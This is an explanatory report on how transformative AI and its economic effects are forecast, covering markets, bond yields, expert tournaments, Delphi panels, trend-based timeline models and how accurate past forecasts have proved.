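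Metaculus, which takes no bets, asks a series of questions about the world five years after AGI. In October 2026, the median forecast for real growth of the world economy was 7.4% a year, with an interquartile range of 3.4% to 11.6%. The median forecast for the share of Americans in work was 40%, compared with about 60% today. These forecasts are closer to the definition of transformative AI than any forecast of when AI will gain a particular capability. Growth of 7.4% would be more than double the recent rate, but well short of the explosive growth that some theorists expect. Only 35 people had answered the growth question, and only 28 the employment question.

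Conditional answers are also easy to mistake for statements about cause. Suppose forecasters gave a lower chance of AGI by 2035 if Congress restricts the sale of AI chips. They might think the restrictions would slow research, or they might think that Congress will act only after an accident and that the accident would slow research. An official considering restrictions would need to know which explanation the forecasters had in mind.

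### Do interest rates show what investors expect?

Bond markets are far larger than any prediction market, and their prices depend on what investors expect over several decades. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they thought it would make people rich or kill them.

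Both prospects make saving less attractive. If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, an extra dollar then will matter less to them than a dollar now, so they will want to spend and borrow more today. If they think they may be dead in 20 years, they have less reason to save for that time. In either case, borrowers must offer higher interest to persuade anyone to lend.

In a simple version of the model, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how much a person already consumes. Let ρ be the yearly rate at which people discount the future out of impatience, g the growth of consumption and d the yearly chance of extinction. Lending a dollar for a year is then just worthwhile if the real interest rate r satisfies

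1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g) / (1 − d).

With 1% impatience, 2% growth and no risk of extinction, r is about 3%. If growth rises to 10%, r rises to 11%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 5% chance of extinction each year, r is 8.4%. The model tends to predict higher rates than bonds pay, so it is better at predicting changes in rates than their level.

The three researchers prefer interest rates to share prices because AI's effect on share prices is ambiguous. Transformative AI could raise company profits, but higher interest rates reduce the present value of those profits, and investors may not know which companies will earn them.

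They tested the link between growth and interest rates by using surveys of expected inflation in many countries to calculate long-term real rates, and found that rates are higher where people expect faster growth. They also cited earlier studies in which people who feared nuclear war or an early death saved less. When they first published the argument in January 2023, American long-term real rates were below 2%, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, safe or dangerous, within the next 30 years.

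That conclusion is too strong if investors are unsure. In the simple model, the 30-year rate rises from 3.0% to 5.6% if investors are certain that growth will jump from 2% to 10% after 20 years. If they give the jump a 50% chance, the rate rises only to 4.1%, less than half as far, because the bond is worth most if the jump doesn't happen, and that possibility has the most influence on its price. Government borrowing, central banks and ageing populations can all move rates by a percentage point. Low rates are good evidence that investors weren't confident of an early transformation, but investors could still have thought it fairly likely.

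Critics also doubt that everyone's consumption would grow. People who expect AI to take their jobs while its owners collect the gains have a reason to save more now, which would lower interest rates. Huge investment in data centres pushes rates up when companies borrow to fund it. Rates could therefore rise because of the construction boom alone, even if beliefs about transformative AI did not change.

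Another objection is that investors may not have thought about the subject properly. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that anyone who knows better can profit by betting that rates will rise. They would only have to wait for other investors to change their minds, not for transformative AI to arrive. That could still take many years, and a fund that bets against long-term bonds loses money in the meantime if rates fall. Few clients would keep their money in such a fund for a decade.

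If economists are right that very capable AI may raise growth only modestly, interest rates could stay low long after such a system exists. That makes them a poor way to estimate when HLMI will arrive, but it helps in forecasting transformative AI, because investors are pricing the change in growth itself rather than a test used as a proxy for it.

Later evidence is hard to reconcile with a market that expects AI to transform the economy. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examined American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, that means investors lowered their forecasts of growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad. The releases may have reassured some investors and disappointed others, but there were too few releases to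 tell these effects apart.

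## How do structured elicitation and small forecasting teams work?

Market prices and bond yields don't show the reasons behind a forecast, and most surveys of AI researchers leave respondents little time to explain theirs. In structured elicitation, which is slower, researchers choose a small group, take its members through a fixed procedure for stating probabilities, and often have them exchange arguments over several rounds. Small forecasting teams work similarly but without outside organisers, studying a question for months and publishing their own answer. Both methods involve fewer people than a mass survey in order to learn more about why people forecast what they do.

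### A tournament with debate

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether experts on existential risk and superforecasters would come to agree if they had enough time to argue. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month contest among 169 people, 80 from one group and 89 from the other, though the institute's accounts differ on which group was larger. Forecasting ended on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

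Participants first forecast alone, then compared forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers next formed teams that mixed the two groups, and finally each mixed team read another team's arguments. People could revise their forecasts at every stage. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The reward for explanations was meant to discourage participants from talking others into worse forecasts.

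The four-month project gave people time that a 15-minute questionnaire doesn't to look things up, notice mistakes and hear the best case against their view. But few experts will commit to four months, and those who do may not be typical. A recruiting post by the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research team, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. People who volunteer to spend a summer discussing human extinction probably take it more seriously than most of their colleagues.

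### Scoring a forecast about 2100

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that could stand in for the distant ones. It proposes reciprocal scoring, in which a forecaster's score depends on how well she predicts another group's forecast. In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted what experts and superforecasters would typically answer.

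As with the Brier score, a squared penalty rewards the forecaster for honestly reporting her expectation, here the median she expects the other group to give. If she believes the other group is careful and as likely to guess too high as too low, that median is also her own best estimate of the probability. The organisers can then reward her within weeks for something close to her honest opinion about 2100.

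The argument fails if an expert thinks the other group is biased. If she sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe but expects superforecasters to say 2%, she should predict 2%. Her score then reflects how well she understands the superforecasters and is very little evidence about whether 10% is right. The participants who were best at these predictions also tended to give the lowest probabilities of disaster from AI. Some evidence links this skill to accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the link holds for questions about the end of the century.

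### Why four months of argument changed so little

The table shows the median forecasts for AI from the tournament's 2023 report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*. In the table, "experts" are the AI specialists, and a "catastrophe" is the death of at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
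| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction about eight times as likely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to lead both groups to shared estimates. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

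One reason is that the two sides had little evidence to argue about. Experts and superforecasters agreed on many questions about the next few years, but disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were meant to give early evidence on. If both groups see a 60% chance that AI will pass some test by 2024, the result will surprise them equally whether it passes or fails, so it gives neither group a reason to move towards the other. The organisers found few useful questions, meaning ones that would be settled soon and on which the groups expected different answers.

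Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that people may search mainly for evidence that supports what they already think when nobody will check their forecasts for decades. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This doesn't show who was right, because a superforecaster who relies on how rarely civilisation has collapsed can be just as selective as an expert who relies on arguments about a technology without precedent.

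The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that people's accuracy on the shorter-term questions was unrelated to their beliefs about existential risk, so those questions also didn't settle whom to trust. The tournament's main benefit was therefore a clearer picture of the disagreement. A mass survey can show that people give different probabilities, but it can't rule out that they would agree after talking for an afternoon. The tournament showed that this was unlikely for these groups.

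### The Delphi method

The Delphi method also lets people respond to each other's reasons, but anonymously, so nobody has to defer to a famous colleague or back down in public. The researchers collect forecasts and written comments, send everyone a summary, and ask for forecasts again.

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study published in June 2026. They asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk in three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts (79%) completed all three. In the later rounds, each expert saw charts of everyone's answers, the anonymous comments and a summary of those comments. Their own earlier answers were already filled in.

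The study dealt with harms up to 2030 and did not include a question about when AGI or transformative AI would arrive. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations take no further measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against those risks. "Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

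Under business as usual, the experts on average gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
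| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

These figures are far above the 0.01% and 0.35% that the 2022 tournament's participants gave for 2030, but the two studies define catastrophe very differently. The tournament's threshold for deaths was 800 times as high, and financial loss alone could never meet it. The $100 billion loss that counts as a catastrophe here is only about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because existing estimates already put the damage from some of these risks above that. Someone could expect several such catastrophes by 2030 without expecting AI to transform society.

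Readers also can't add the risks together. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the risks tended to happen together, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the study's figure for the most likely single risk. The study didn't include a question about the combined probability, and many of the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

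The written comments let the researchers find out how people had read a question, which a mass survey usually doesn't allow. Experts rated the risk of harm to AI systems low, but their comments showed that they had struggled to apply a scale designed for harm to people. The researchers left those ratings out of the main charts. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, by contrast, researchers still have to guess whether respondents think of physical work when they read "occupation".

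Experts still differed sharply over how probable the worst outcomes were after answering the question repeatedly, so the averages don't represent a shared opinion. Any agreement that did emerge may be partly due to experts moving towards the answers they saw, as on a standing panel, or to a fifth of them dropping out before the end.

Selection is a bigger concern. The 826 invitations the researchers could track brought in 163 participants, and the other 109 came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff of AI safety institutes, risk managers at large companies, academics and government officials. Participants needed experience or publications in fields such as AI governance and risk. They rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of ratings ranged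 from 34 to 163. An expert on a danger usually knows more about it than a randomly chosen author of AI papers, but may have chosen the field because the danger seemed large. The researchers warn that such experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

### Separating AI from the economy

Two economists who expect American growth of 2.4% and 4% a year could disagree about AI, about the economy, or about both. Suppose they agree that growth will be 2% without rapid AI progress and 6% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%. Their overall forecasts are then

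0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.

Suppose instead that both give rapid progress a 20% chance, but one thinks it would bring growth of 4% and the other 12%. Their overall forecasts are again 2.4% and 4%. A survey that asked only for the overall forecast would get the same answers in both cases, though better evidence about AI progress would help resolve the disagreement only in the first.

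Conditional elicitation asks for the probability of each scenario separately from the outcome within it. Karger and colleagues used it in their 2026 study of AI's economic effects, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Their slow, moderate and rapid scenarios describe what AI will be able to do by 2030 and are similar to those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Respondents gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast the economy under each one and overall.

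The table shows the economists' answers: the average probability of each scenario and, below it, median forecasts.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | – |
| Yearly growth of the economy, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Yearly growth in labor productivity around 2050 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Workers' share of national income, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
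| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2050 | 25% | 44.7% | 62% | 40% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

The format also exposes contradictions, because a person's forecast for overall growth should equal the average of their growth forecasts for each scenario, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. The economists' combined figures give 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5%, which matches their forecast for overall growth. Medians don't have to match this way, but an individual's forecasts should be consistent. When they weren't, the researchers wrote to the person and offered a chance to revise them.

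The economists expected AI to advance a great deal, with a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress, yet they forecast economic growth close to the recent rate. The reason they gave most often was that earlier technologies took decades to spread. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected changes with historical parallels. In that scenario, the share of American adults in the labor force would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with roughly half of the decline, or about ten million jobs, due to AI. The study's AI experts, who were policy researchers and AI company staff, forecast growth of 5.3% around 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 3.5% among economists. Both figures are far below the 30% that some theorists have discussed.

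### How much of the disagreement is about AI?

Karger and colleagues then split the variance in the forecasts into two parts. One part exists because the scenarios have different expected growth, and the other would remain, on average, even if everyone knew which scenario would happen. They divided each part into individual forecasters' uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters, as Murphy and colleagues had done for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

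In the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounted for 79% of the variance, and disagreement between economists about it accounted for 16%. Uncertainty about which scenario would happen accounted for 5%, and disagreement about that for 0.3%. The pattern was similar for employment, inequality and household income. In the forecasts for the labor force in 2050, disagreement about the effects of AI accounted for 40% of the variance, and disagreement about AI progress for 0.2%. These results contradict the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become.

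A rough calculation gives the same result. The middle half of the economists' estimates of the chance of rapid progress ran from 6.7% to 20%. They expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so that 13-point gap changes expected growth by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. By contrast, the middle half of their growth forecasts within the rapid scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a difference of 1.6 percentage points.

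Disagreement about AI hardly affects the growth forecast here because most of these economists think that even very capable AI would change growth only a little. If they all expected 30% growth from rapid progress, the same difference in probability would move the forecast by nearly four percentage points, and Cunningham would be right about them. The result describes the participants, and Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may lack people who expect the fastest progress and the largest effects.

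Two people who imagine different technologies under the label "rapid" may also seem to disagree about economics when they actually disagree about AI. The scenarios combine mental work with robotics, and respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues think this consistency limits the problem. They also had to infer part of each forecaster's uncertainty, because they had asked for a range of outcomes only in the rapid scenario and overall. The inferred numbers were impossible for between 11% and 21% of the economists, depending on the question, and the researchers dropped those forecasts.

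The economists who completed the eight-hour questionnaire were younger and less cited than those invited, and a larger share worked in Europe. Only two came from the list of very well-known economists. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to most results, but it can't correct for economists declining to take part because of their opinions.

### Small teams with a record

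Samotsvety is a group of forecasters with some of the best results in public competitions. Its members study a question, compare their probabilities and reasons, and publish a combined figure. In January 2023 they put the chance of AGI by 2030 at roughly 30%. They have given AI disasters much higher probabilities than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did.

A good forecasting record therefore doesn't lead to a particular view of AI. The tournament's superforecasters outnumbered Samotsvety's members and had a financial reason to think carefully about what others would say. Samotsvety's members have probably spent longer on AI and know more about the technology. But they chose the subject and each other, and people who talk regularly tend to share assumptions. A combined figure from such a team may contain little more independent information than one well-prepared person's answer,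 even though it looks like a small poll.

The AI Futures Project is a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Eli Lifland, a member of Samotsvety, also makes forecasts there. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It uses a model to calculate a date from measured trends, rather than combining many people's dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland each enter their own estimates where measurements are missing.

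### From task length to a date

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved the date by which he gives this a 50% chance from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

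The main measurement is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes with a given success rate. If the horizon is now H, an automated coder needs a horizon of R, and the horizon doubles every d months, the wait in months is

d × log₂(R/H).

METR's data provide H and most of the evidence for d. Nobody has measured R, the length of task AI must manage before a company could do without engineers, so each forecaster has to estimate it by judgment.

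Kokotajlo changed two of these inputs in April. He cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, because METR's revised measurements showed a faster trend and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had kept up with it. He also lowered the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland cut the doubling time to 4.5 months.

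A simplified calculation shows how much each change matters. It starts from the April 2026 record of 1.5 hours at 80% success and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours. Reaching three years of work, or 6,000 hours, takes about 12 doublings, and reaching one year takes about 10.4. The last column of the table assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, since the team's model allows progress to accelerate as AI helps develop better AI.

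| Inputs | Date if doublings stay equally long | Date if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling in 5.5 months, three-year tasks | October 2031 | August 2029 |
| Doubling in 5.5 months, one-year tasks | January 2031 | May 2029 |
| Doubling in 4 months, three-year tasks | April 2030 | September 2028 |
| Doubling in 4 months, one-year tasks | October 2029 | July 2028 |

The last column happens to be close to Kokotajlo's own medians before and after the update, though the team's model is more elaborate and the 10% is only an illustration. In the table, the change in his doubling-time estimate moved the date more than lowering the requirement from three years to one. A task three times as long takes only about 1.6 more doublings, whereas a change in the doubling time affects every doubling.

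Acceleration matters at least as much, bringing the date forward by 15 to 26 months depending on the row. METR's past measurements can't show how strongly AI will speed up its own development. Although the forecast uses data, its most important assumptions concern horizons a thousand times longer than those METR had measured. The forecast also uses Opus 4.6 twice, as a point on the trend and as the reason for a lower requirement. That can be legitimate if Kokotajlo learned something from using the model that its score didn't show, but the two changes aren't independent evidence.

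Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and measurements, but their dates are two years apart, which is more than either of them changed his date in response to three months of news. Kokotajlo also gives some weight to evidence that the formula leaves out, such as the rapid growth in sales of coding agents, his team's grading of *AI 2027*, and the views of AI company researchers he respects, who expect automated research even sooner than he does. He notes that many other researchers expect it later.

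When the AI Futures Project changes a forecast, readers can see which input changed, replace it with their own estimate and recalculate the date, whereas readers of a survey usually can't find out why its median moved. But the project's estimates come from two people, who are publicly known for expecting AI to advance quickly. An automated coder also falls short of transformative AI, since a company could replace its programmers well before AI changed the rest of the economy. The team separately forecasts AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and in April those dates also moved about a year and a half earlier. All these April dates predate the team's mid-August update and its change of method.

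## How accurate have these sources been so far?

Only a few very old forecasts of HLMI or transformative AI can be scored yet. In Michie's 1972 poll, the median estimate for a machine of adult human intelligence was 50 years. No such machine existed by the end of 2022, but one missed date is little evidence about anyone's judgment. Checks on accuracy therefore rely on shorter-term questions, such as how well AI will score on a particular test next year.

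Many of these nearer questions are about the same trend. AI has improved at mathematics, programming and exams together, because the same models and training methods lie behind all three. Someone who underestimated those methods would have been wrong about every test at once. If n forecasts have errors of similar size, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as

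n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks count as 1.7 independent tests and 39 count as just under two.

### Milestones in the Expert Survey

Respondents to the 2016 wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI expected AI to reach many of the survey's milestones within ten years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) noted that this would make it possible to check how reliable individual experts were. Levermore (2023) checked the group's median forecasts, scoring them against his judgment of whether AI had publicly achieved each narrow task by early 2023. By his count, the experts had expected AI to reach nine milestones by then, and it had reached ten.

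Their Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. The score may mostly reflect how uncertain the questions were, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who answers 30% or 70% each time also averages 0.21. Levermore also tested whether the experts had generally expected things too late or too early. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected everything later by a factor of 1.5, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor.

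These figures depend on one person's judgments. Levermore's result rose from 0.19 to 0.21 when he changed his mind about two milestones. In the discussion under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, one reader gave a history essay by GPT-3.5 a 5 or perhaps a 6, below the high mark the milestone required. Levermore thought GPT-4 would pass. OpenAI had probably finished building it by February 2023, but his rules excluded it.

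Nobody seems to have scored the 2022 and 2023 waves in the same way, and many of their forecasts aren't due yet. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033. For a few tasks, other test results give a rough idea of how the forecasts are doing. The first two results below come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

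| Milestone | Respondents' 50% date | Closest test result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | About 2027 in the 2022 wave, about 2025 in the 2023 wave | 80.9% of a set of real Python problems solved by the end of 2025 | Automated tests |
| Fine-tune a language model | 2028 or earlier in the 2023 wave | An average of 1.13 by the end of 2025 on machine-learning tasks where human experts score 1 | Automated scoring |
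| Build a payment-processing website | 2028 or earlier in the 2023 wave | 80% success by May 2026 on software tasks that take an expert about three hours | METR |

Each of these tests differs from the milestone it is compared with. Real Python problems are harder than the Python milestone, so AI must have reached that milestone by the end of 2025, and probably a year or two earlier. The 2022 respondents, who answered a few months before ChatGPT came out, predicted too late a date for it. The other two results also suggest that AI is ahead of the forecasts, but less clearly, because the machine-learning score covers only five of that benchmark's seven tasks and a payment site has to handle money safely as well as work.

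Respondents in later waves also gave later dates than those in the 2016 wave for most of the tasks the waves shared. If Levermore is correct that the 2016 dates were about right, this change made the forecasts worse. But part of the change was unavoidable. A person answering in 2022 can't name an earlier year, so once AI has achieved a task, the forecast for it can only move later.

### The 2022 tournament, three years on

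The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later happened, as reported in the institute's post *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
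|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each of the four results 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios and get odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. If all four happened because language models improved unexpectedly fast, the odds would be closer to a typical single ratio, about 2.8 to 1. The true odds are probably closer to the lower figure.

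Although the participants underestimated progress in AI, they overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and these climate questions. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, which may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

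### AI Digest's forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's survey for 2025 had 421 respondents, most of whom it reached through X and its own newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results Epoch AI reports. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and the last column shows how many of those ranges did contain it.

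| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real Python problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
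| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right on the whole, with two very close, two too low and one too high. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result was 66.3%, but later raised the result to 72.6%, so the forecast now looks slightly less accurate. Some respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high, perhaps partly because of faults in the benchmark, though Epoch AI doubted this at the time.

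The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median made afterwards was around 10% too high. These errors largely cancelled out when AI Digest pooled the answers.

The revenue forecast had the largest error. Respondents predicted $16 billion, and the actual figure was 1.9 times that. Roughly half of the error came from the questionnaire's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue actually grew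 about 4.8 times.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They put the chance of a higher rating at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. These outcomes depend on OpenAI's judgment as well as on what its models can do.

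About 77% of all the ranges in the last column contained the result, close to the 80% that good calibration requires. But these roughly 900 ranges cover only seven outcomes, so a single unexpected result could have made more than a hundred more of them miss. Also, fewer than half of the respondents gave any ranges.

### Two early results from the expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's first results suggest that its members also underestimate progress on benchmarks. In late 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark that adds new problem sets over time. The median expert expected 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on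 the set for the third quarter of 2025, matching the median forecast for 2030.

But a reader of the institute's post points out that the set has only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts' 14% meant about two problems. With only 15 problems, a model that scores 33% could have a true success rate on such problems anywhere between about 15% and 58%. The question also resolves on the highest score on any set, so one unusually easy set can raise the result, whatever the scores on the others. The forecast was too low, but it is an exaggeration to say that five years' progress happened in a few weeks.

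The second result concerns METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time. In spring 2026, panelists expected the record to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR's result for the Mythos preview raised the record to 3.1 hours. Measured in doublings, that was almost nine-tenths of the growth they had expected by December.

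Unless METR revises its measurements downwards, even modest progress would take the record past 3.4 hours. If the record doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimates, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of the year. But this evidence is a single jump by one model, and it reflects the same broad trend in programming ability as the LiveCodeBench Pro result, so the two results are not two fully independent tests of the panel.

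### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's valuation shows how this kind of grading works. The scenario, published in April 2025, had the leading company reaching a valuation of $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after six months, so progress on this measure was about a third as fast as forecast.

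The scenario also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on how the authors combine their 15 numerical predictions. Seven are about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. Averaging all 15 equally gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors think computing power is a weaker indicator of AI capability than the other measures, so they prefer to average within each subject first, which gives 58% to 66%.

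The result for METR's time horizon also depends on the comparison chosen. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the graph the authors originally published, but that graph contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace on a typical path from their model that matches the scenario's dates. Either comparison is defensible, but a forecaster who can choose between them afterwards can make a forecast look better or worse. The authors also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace, and some of those verdicts are debatable. One reader objected to the prediction that companies would update models "frequently" because it didn't specify how often.

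The authors' dates therefore got later. The scenario had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those times by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the authors got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Public predictions of rapid AI progress often overestimate its speed. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review by one author, found that most of the predictions it checked for 2025 had overestimated AI, but warned that people who make striking predictions tend to be those who expect a lot from AI. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes grades for its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 (48%) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. It is hard to judge this record without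 knowing how likely the report's authors thought each prediction was.

### Is AI always 20 years away?

If people always predict that AI is about 20 years away, their predictions reflect habit more than knowledge of AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for this habit in 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Of the 62 predictions that the pair attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were no more useful than the others.

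They also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

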